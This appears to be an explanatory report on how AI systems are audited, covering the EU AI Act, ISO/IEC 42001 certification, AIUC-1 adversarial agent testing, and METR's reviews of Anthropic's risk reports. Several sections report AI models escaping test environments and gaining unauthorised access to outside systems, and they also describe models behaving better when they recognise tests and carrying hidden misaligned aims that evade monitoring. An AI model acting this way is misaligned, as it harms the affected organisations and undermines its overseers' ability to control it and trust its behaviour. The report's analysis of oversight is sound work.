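The Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories are expected to have qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own staff, test models with systemic risk.

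The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the developer has shown that the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators but could not find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is practical when few people have the necessary skills, but the Commission has to check that the search was genuine.

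Developers that do not sign the Code can comply with the Act in another way, so refusing outside evaluation does not automatically break the law. Signing does not guarantee compliance, though the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The Code's evaluators do not issue certificates, and a poor result does not stop a release unless the Commission acts on it.

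In September 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, by the testing firm Nemko Digital, reported that the Commission had begun asking leading developers about the access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' advice.

### What the AI Office had opened by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers received no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

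The most serious inquiry concerns incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

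In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall for any general-purpose model under the Act.

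The Commission's legal case may be difficult. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether that exemption applies to models that escape during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The outcome may depend on whether the companies were already selling the models involved or versions of them. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Commission could have little power over some dangerous events until the developer releases the model.

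### Whether later enforcement can replace audits before sale

The main objection to self-assessment is that outsiders will not examine most high-risk systems before people use them. New York City requires an independent bias audit for hiring tools, for example, but the EU lets the maker assess the same tool itself. A company that wants to launch quickly has a reason to interpret weak test results generously.

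Self-assessment costs less than assessment by a notified body and avoids a queue for the few bodies available. It also produces a technical file that the provider must keep for ten years, so an authority that suspects a problem can examine it. Unlike New York's agency, EU authorities will be able to take a biased tool off the market. A careful self-assessment backed by a credible threat of inspection could protect job seekers better than a yearly audit with no consequences.

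The threat of a fine is credible only if authorities have a reasonable chance of finding a breach. Suppose a company with a turnover of €400 million could save €300,000 by skipping proper bias tests. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, so a 2 per cent chance of paying it would cancel the saving. But authorities would rarely impose the maximum for a first breach. If the likely fine were €1 million, the chance of paying it would have to be 30 per cent to cancel the saving. A small company with a turnover of €8 million could be fined at most €240,000, which is less than the €300,000 saving. Losing the right to sell the product would probably matter much more to such a company than the fine.

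Breaches will be hard to detect in some AI systems. Rejected job applicants, for example, seldom know enough to complain, as New York has found. EU authorities can inspect companies without waiting for a complaint, but they need staff who can understand the companies' files and repeat their tests.

Public bodies and certain companies, such as banks that use AI for credit scoring, will also have to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission was testing a template for these assessments in late 2026. The assessments could alert authorities to problems, but they too are self-assessments.

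The same problem arises with general-purpose models, though far fewer companies are involved. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to use all its powers, up to and including removing models from the market.

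The Commission has been building some of this capacity. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, and the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). A few dozen specialists could examine several important models in depth, though probably not every new version.

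For high-risk systems, national authorities would need similar expertise across thousands of products. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess more of the sensitive uses without a new law, but it has to consider whether enough of these bodies exist to do the work.

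## Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 and other commercial assurance

Many companies pay for AI audits that no law requires, usually to reassure customers. The best known is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A private certifier examines how a company manages its AI systems, and the company can lose its certificate if it doesn't fix problems. The certificate does not replace the conformity assessment that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

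Two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company that follows it has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held certificates by August 2026, according to the think tank CEPA.

Nobody keeps an official worldwide count of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, which sells training courses, cites an estimate of about 350 by mid-2026. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, a similar standard for information security. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore still rare, though the holders include companies whose models many others use.

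### From the scope to the certificate

The company first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. The certifier must check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks, but the scope need not include everything the company sells. The certificate that AWS obtained in November 2024 covered only Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, so customers could not rely on it for other AWS services.

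The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the company's policies, risk assessments and plans. This stage usually takes two days at LRQA, a certifier. In the second, auditors interview staff, watch work being done and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* warns clients that sampling can miss problems.

NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces the detailed rules for certifiers in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under these rules, a company may withhold confidential material such as source code, but the audit cannot go ahead if the certifier cannot audit adequately without it.

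Certifiers call a finding a "nonconformity". The auditor must link it to a specific requirement and to evidence. The auditor must not suggest a cause or a solution, because the certifier could then end up auditing its own advice. LRQA classes a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or has failed, or if there is significant doubt that the system can achieve its aims. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet done significant damage. The table combines the general rules with LRQA's practice at surveillance visits.

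| When the auditor finds the problem | Minor nonconformity | Major nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| First certification | Certifier must accept the company's plan to correct it | Certifier must verify the correction; if it cannot within six months, it repeats the second stage |
| Surveillance visit | LRQA normally checks the correction at the next visit | LRQA returns, normally within three months, as the first step towards suspension |
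| Renewal | Certifier must accept the company's plan | Certifier must verify the correction before the old certificate expires |

Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier makes a surveillance visit at least once a year and audits the whole management system again in the third year. One certifier, LRQA, normally visits every six months. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

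### A chatbot without an impact assessment

Suppose a travel company gets a certificate in January 2027 that covers all the AI systems its customers use. In April its marketing department buys a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, bringing the number of systems to 12. In July an auditor picks four of the 12 and asks for each one's impact assessment, a document required by the standard on how a system could affect people. If the auditor picks at random, the chatbot has only a one in three chance of being included.

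The auditor picks the chatbot and finds that the company has no assessment for it. Because the company assessed the other three systems properly, the auditor records a minor nonconformity. If all four assessments had been missing, the finding would probably have been major.

The company has to find the cause. It discovers that its procedure requires an assessment when its own engineers launch a system, but not when another department buys one. So it assesses the chatbot and changes its purchasing rules to prevent a recurrence. In January 2028 the auditor reads the new assessment, sees that the company has also assessed two tools it bought in the autumn, and closes the finding.

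If the company instead assesses the chatbot but leaves the purchasing rules alone, the auditor finds in January that nobody has assessed the two newer tools. The first repair did not work, so the auditor records a major nonconformity, and finds no improvement at a follow-up visit in April. The certifier DNV lists an inadequate response to nonconformities among its grounds for suspending a certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid.

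A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company still does nothing, it could lose the certificate in October 2028, 15 months after the first finding. The certifier could instead remove the bought tools from the certificate's scope and let the company keep it for the rest. The chatbot can keep answering customers throughout, because a certifier has no power to switch it off.

### Who checks the certifiers

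Certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates. National accreditation bodies assess the certifiers, and a large certifier may have several accreditations. BSI, a British certifier, has accreditations from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Some accreditation bodies had already begun accrediting certifiers by then. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certifier, according to IAF (2025), an international association of accreditation bodies. ANAB, the American accreditation body, now lists the final version among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

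The new standard bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from doing those clients' internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, and 24 hours of training. The team as a whole must be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

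One year of experience with AI is not much for someone auditing a frontier model developer, though the certifier can add technical experts to the audit team. Experienced auditors are also scarce. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI audits normally required.

A company chooses and pays its certifier even when the certifier is accredited, though the rules require certifiers to show that commercial pressure does not compromise their decisions.

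### What the certificate does not show

Certification does not mean that a company's chatbot is good. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, and under the certification rules the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". CEPA points out that the certificates held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

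Suppose the travel company's chatbot gives wrong refund advice in 8 per cent of conversations. The company could record that figure in its impact assessment, decide that the risk is acceptable because an employee approves every refund, and satisfy the auditor. If it had promised to keep errors below 2 per cent, the auditor could raise a nonconformity, because auditors check whether the company meets its own objectives. A company therefore has some reason to avoid ambitious targets. Large platforms have a similar incentive when they set the benchmarks for their audits under the Digital Services Act.

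There is still a good case for auditing management, because a working process should make the company test each new version of the chatbot. But that case depends on good processes producing better systems, and researchers have not yet established how reliably they do.

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Both companies held certificates that August. A certifier could reasonably ask at its next visit whether the management system had failed, but only if the certificate's scope includes internal testing.

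### Examining the system as well as its management

Other kinds of assurance examine the AI system more closely. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications, such as a chatbot together with its company's documents and filters, rather than the model alone. Such a test could have measured the travel chatbot's 8 per cent error rate.

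*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that covers both management and results. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people a system affects, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a scoring grid to rate each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and for the results. The final report gives the system one of four overall grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

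The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private company had built and then abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed the project through to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and a designer said it had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed seven people about it, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people's housing but had no way to find out.

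These findings are useful, and a document check might well have missed them, but they came from interviews. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, so they have not yet shown that the half of the procedure concerned with results works. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The experts were mostly positive, though one found the procedure too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

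Companies may not want this much scrutiny. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues suggest starting assurance early, when mistakes are cheaper to correct. They were partly funded by a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance.

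### Audits tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up had raised $15 million and planned to sell insurance for agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares the idea with car safety, where independent bodies do the crash testing rather than carmakers such as Toyota.

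An AIUC-1 audit examines the agent itself. AIUC attacks the agent with prompts meant to make it leak data, produce harmful output or misuse its tools, and an outside firm then audits the vendor's controls. Sensiba, which sells these audits, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. The voice AI company ElevenLabs had to put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks to qualify for insurance, according to AiNews. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change often.

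In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the certification. The framework does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and social requirements. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

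Zeltser's main concern is that one company, AIUC, wrote the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents.

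That reply has some merit. Suppose AIUC earns $100,000 from certifying and insuring an agent, but careless testing misses a fault that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $3 million insured loss. The expected loss is $150,000, which is more than AIUC earned, so it has a financial incentive to test carefully. That incentive is much weaker if the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, or if the harm never leads to a claim. For example, an agent might give worse service to customers with foreign names for years without any of them noticing.

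The scheme's other supporters are not entirely independent of it either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public register and, according to Sensiba, helped develop the framework.

### What a company can lose without a regulator

BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification* lists failure to resolve major nonconformities as a ground for withdrawing a certificate. A company that loses its certificate must stop advertising it. If a company misuses a certificate, the certifier can suspend or withdraw it, publicise the misuse or go to court. The IAF register of certificates alerts buyers when a certificate on their watchlist is suspended, withdrawn or out of date.

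The financial damage depends on what the company has promised. If the travel company's contract with an airline requires a valid certificate, the airline may be able to end the contract or demand a discount. Without that requirement, the airline may do nothing. An insurer that requires certification could refuse to renew cover.

In the United States, a company that keeps advertising a suspended certificate could face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission or a lawsuit from a customer who relied on the claim. Calling a chatbot "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" could also mislead buyers even while the certificate is valid, because the certifier examined how the company manages AI, not the chatbot itself.

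There are no well-known cases of a company losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That is weak evidence that certified companies are doing well, since the standard is new and certifiers keep audit reports confidential. Certifiers must confirm the status of a particular certificate on request, but the rules do not require them to publish how many certificates they have suspended, or why. When someone complains about a certified company, the certifier, the company and the complainant decide together whether to make the outcome public.

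## Voluntary outside reviews of frontier AI companies

Several frontier AI companies have let outsiders examine their safety claims, though no law required it. These reviewers usually publish their conclusions, whereas firms that certify AI management keep their audit reports confidential. The reviewers cannot fine a company, order a fix or block a release, so the consequences depend on how the company and the public react.

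The fullest public record concerns Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR. It did this as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risk as its models improve.

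### How METR reviewed the reports of early 2026

METR next reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. It received an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March. It published reviews of both, so readers could see how its assessment changed between the two versions (METR, 2026).

In May METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how people in the company used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research considerably, and so add to the danger, well before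 it automated research completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but in an updated version of its own *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion.

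For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside an AI company could escape its control.

### The October 2026 review of misalignment risk

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" as of July, up from "very low" in its previous report.

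Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to cause serious harm unnoticed. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that hidden misalignment confined to certain situations would also do little expected harm. Two more claims concern safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases, though it is less confident about a model with hidden misalignment across all its behaviour. The last two claims are that the company has considered the right dangers and that the risk of somebody deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

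Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public could not see. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but because they did not test the models or check the company's records for this review, they had to trust Anthropic to have described the evidence accurately.

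Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change any of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The examples withheld from the public also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

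The reason for agreeing matters because capabilities change quickly. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, a 1 per cent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. If the chance that the model could cause a catastrophe rises to 20 per cent for a more capable successor, the risk becomes one in 100, even though the company's training and safeguards are as good as before. A "low" rating that depends on weak capabilities may therefore not apply to the next model.

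The review also shows why the public report alone could mislead readers. Anthropic had good reasons to withhold some details of its monitoring, since they could help someone evade it. But the withheld examples made the company's position look worse than the public report did, and only an outsider who had seen them could warn the public of that.

### From reading a report to working in the office

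Anthropic made its largest change to these reviews on 15 October, five days before METR published its criticisms, so their publication did not prompt the change. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had promised stronger outside assessment the month before, and had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

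Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can no longer veto publication. METR can also disclose whether Anthropic has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

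METR published the first results on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more specific than METR's earlier complaints about weak evidence, because it concerns whether the models had reached a threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

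The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In response, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

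The reviewers with the most access had to leave out much of their best evidence, while those with the least access published everything they wrote. This is partly unavoidable, since deeper access reveals more secrets. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also plausible from a safety perspective, because helping competitors build powerful AI faster could add to the danger. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Nor can they easily judge METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. This matters because METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

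Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts to find the three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models that it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to correct an incomplete disclosure before METR had examined them.

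OpenAI allowed much narrower access after its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices answering seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). METR's was the only external investigation of the breach. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses.

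### Whether the reviewers are independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as an accountant doing an audit, conflicts of interest would probably force METR to withdraw.

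Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These rules address financial conflicts of interest more directly than the usual arrangement, in which the client pays the auditor, but friendship and the need for continued access can still influence an evaluator. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes, but they cannot show whether METR would be as frank about a finding that might end the relationship.

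Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could publicise the fact but could not continue its work. The new terms, which took effect a month after Gyges wrote, strengthen METR's position somewhat by removing the veto. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Several evaluators with different specialities and staff would be harder for the company to influence than one.

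### A proposal for fuller audits

METR's October review covered one kind of risk at one company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, including three people from METR, proposed that audits of frontier developers cover four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. For each, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the company's models, including those that only its own staff use, as well as its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

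The proposal's lowest assurance level, AAL-1, matches best practice in early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for all frontier developers. An auditor at this level cannot rule out deliberate concealment. METR's October review did not reach even AAL-1, because the reviewers did not query any models.

AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, the auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, though access alone does not determine the level. A team of six with access to everything but time to examine only a tenth of it would still have to trust the company about the rest.

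An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, but Brundage and colleagues want companies to test parts of them now, to have them ready if the risks become severe enough.

The proposed independence rules go beyond disclosing who pays whom. Standard contract terms would stop a company from approaching several auditors and choosing the least demanding. Auditors would set their own tests and measures instead of checking the ones the company had picked. This would change reviews like the one in October, in which METR assessed an argument Anthropic had constructed. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions.

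Every audit report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, senior managers and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text, while the public might get a redacted version. The report would also list the conditions under which its conclusions remained valid. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model was safe for internal use as long as it could not send emails. If the company later connected it to an email account, that conclusion would automatically lapse until somebody repeated the work.

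Brundage and colleagues suggest creating a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, which would give companies a financial reason to take part even without a general law requiring audits.

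### How much access an audit needs

Auditors often ask for deeper access to a model, and companies often refuse. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps compared with data (the number of queries an auditor can make) and computing power. They simulated an auditor by training a "probe", a small neural network, to detect a particular problem in other models. They varied all three resources and recorded how well the probe performed with each combination.

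At the lowest level of access, the probe received only a model's answers. At the next level, it also received the scores behind the answers. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The number of adjustable values in the probe measured computing power. The table shows the three tasks.

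| Task for the probe | Models examined | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More data and computing power |
| Detect when a developer passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to the model, especially its early layers |
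| Detect when a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer; data and computing power helped modestly |

For the first task, the researchers trained classifiers with a wide range of gaps between two groups, by rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. The gap is an average, and averages from small samples are unreliable. Suppose a model approves exactly half the applicants in each group. An auditor who tests 50 people from each will typically measure a false gap of around 10 percentage points by chance. With 5,000 from each, the typical error falls to about one point.

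The second task is more like detecting cheating. A lender might receive a test application from a woman and report the answer its model gives for an otherwise identical man. Each answer looks normal by itself, so asking for more answers may not reveal the substitution. The model's internal calculations are more useful because they still reflect the real input.

In the third task, one hidden layer was enough for most of the improvement. When the probe had to detect kinds of lies that were not in its training, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

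Companies and auditors could use these results to negotiate access. If an auditor with 100 queries and no internal access does as well as one with 40 queries and the model's raw scores, a company that wants to protect the scores could offer 60 more queries instead. For some tasks, though, no number of queries would be an adequate substitute. Reviews of misalignment probably resemble the second and third tasks more than the first, which supports METR's case for working inside the company.

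The experiments are far from a real audit. The researchers used the correct answers to train the probe, but an auditor looking for hidden misalignment would not have those answers. The classifiers in the fairness test had only five inputs. Other auditing methods might do better with the same resources, so the results show what is possible with a given level of access, but not the most an auditor could achieve.

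### When the methods are behind the models

Better access would not solve every problem, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an advanced model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Models can score well on alignment tests, for example, because their training taught them to pass tests of that kind.

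Anthropic acknowledges related limits in its August report. Its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and so behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Their capabilities may also increase suddenly as the company trains larger models. An auditor who repeated the company's tests perfectly would face the same limits.

Cotra would therefore like outside reviewers to work more like scientists, by developing their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other researchers could then check the reviewer's judgement, and a company would gain less from hiring a friendly reviewer. METR tried to do this in its report on the OpenAI breach, though it did not publish the prompts for its analysis. The approach is hard to follow when a company redacts the most informative material, as happened in METR's November study of Anthropic.

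Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has likewise said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### Whether a company's own commitments bind it

A critical review can damage a company's reputation, but METR's reviews have been hard to use against Anthropic because METR has repeatedly agreed that the risk was low or very low, even while finding fault with the evidence. Both Anthropic and its critics can fairly cite these findings, which give customers no clear guidance on whether to keep using Claude.

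A company's own commitments could give a review more definite consequences. If a developer has promised to stop training when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable, a reviewer's finding that the evidence is inadequate gives it a reason to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained unilateral commitments of this kind until February 2026, when the company dropped them in version 3.

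Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts an exchange about this decision between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed it among several reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and Amodei defended the decision as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. A company that paused alone might lose that influence while its competitors continued.

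This is a serious argument, and a rigid promise can backfire when the science is changing as fast as Cotra describes. But Anthropic presumably knew when it made the promise that stopping would be costly and that competitors might not follow. A commitment to stop is useful mainly in that situation, since a company doesn't need a promise to do what already suits it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. The new policy may still influence the company, but Mowshowitz sees flexibility as its basic principle.

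Nobody outside Anthropic could prevent the change. A US company that secretly broke a published safety promise might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, but Anthropic announced its new policy openly. The company has since changed other parts of the policy, and its August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be sensible, but they mean that the audited company can change the criterion between audits. A legal duty to be audited, like the one in Illinois, applies even if a company no longer wants to take part.

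Voluntary commitments have had some value. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and METR's team was at work within about a month. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, which must have put them at some disadvantage in a competitive market. Amodei also cites strong biological safeguards and the delayed release of a model as sacrifices. In each case, though, the company itself decided that the sacrifice was worthwhile. These steps don't show what a company would do if it disagreed with a reviewer who told it to stop.

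## Audit laws for frontier AI developers in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The vote was 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In September, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. An audit that finds a problem does not automatically lead to a fine or an order in either state.

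### Which companies need an audit, and what it covers

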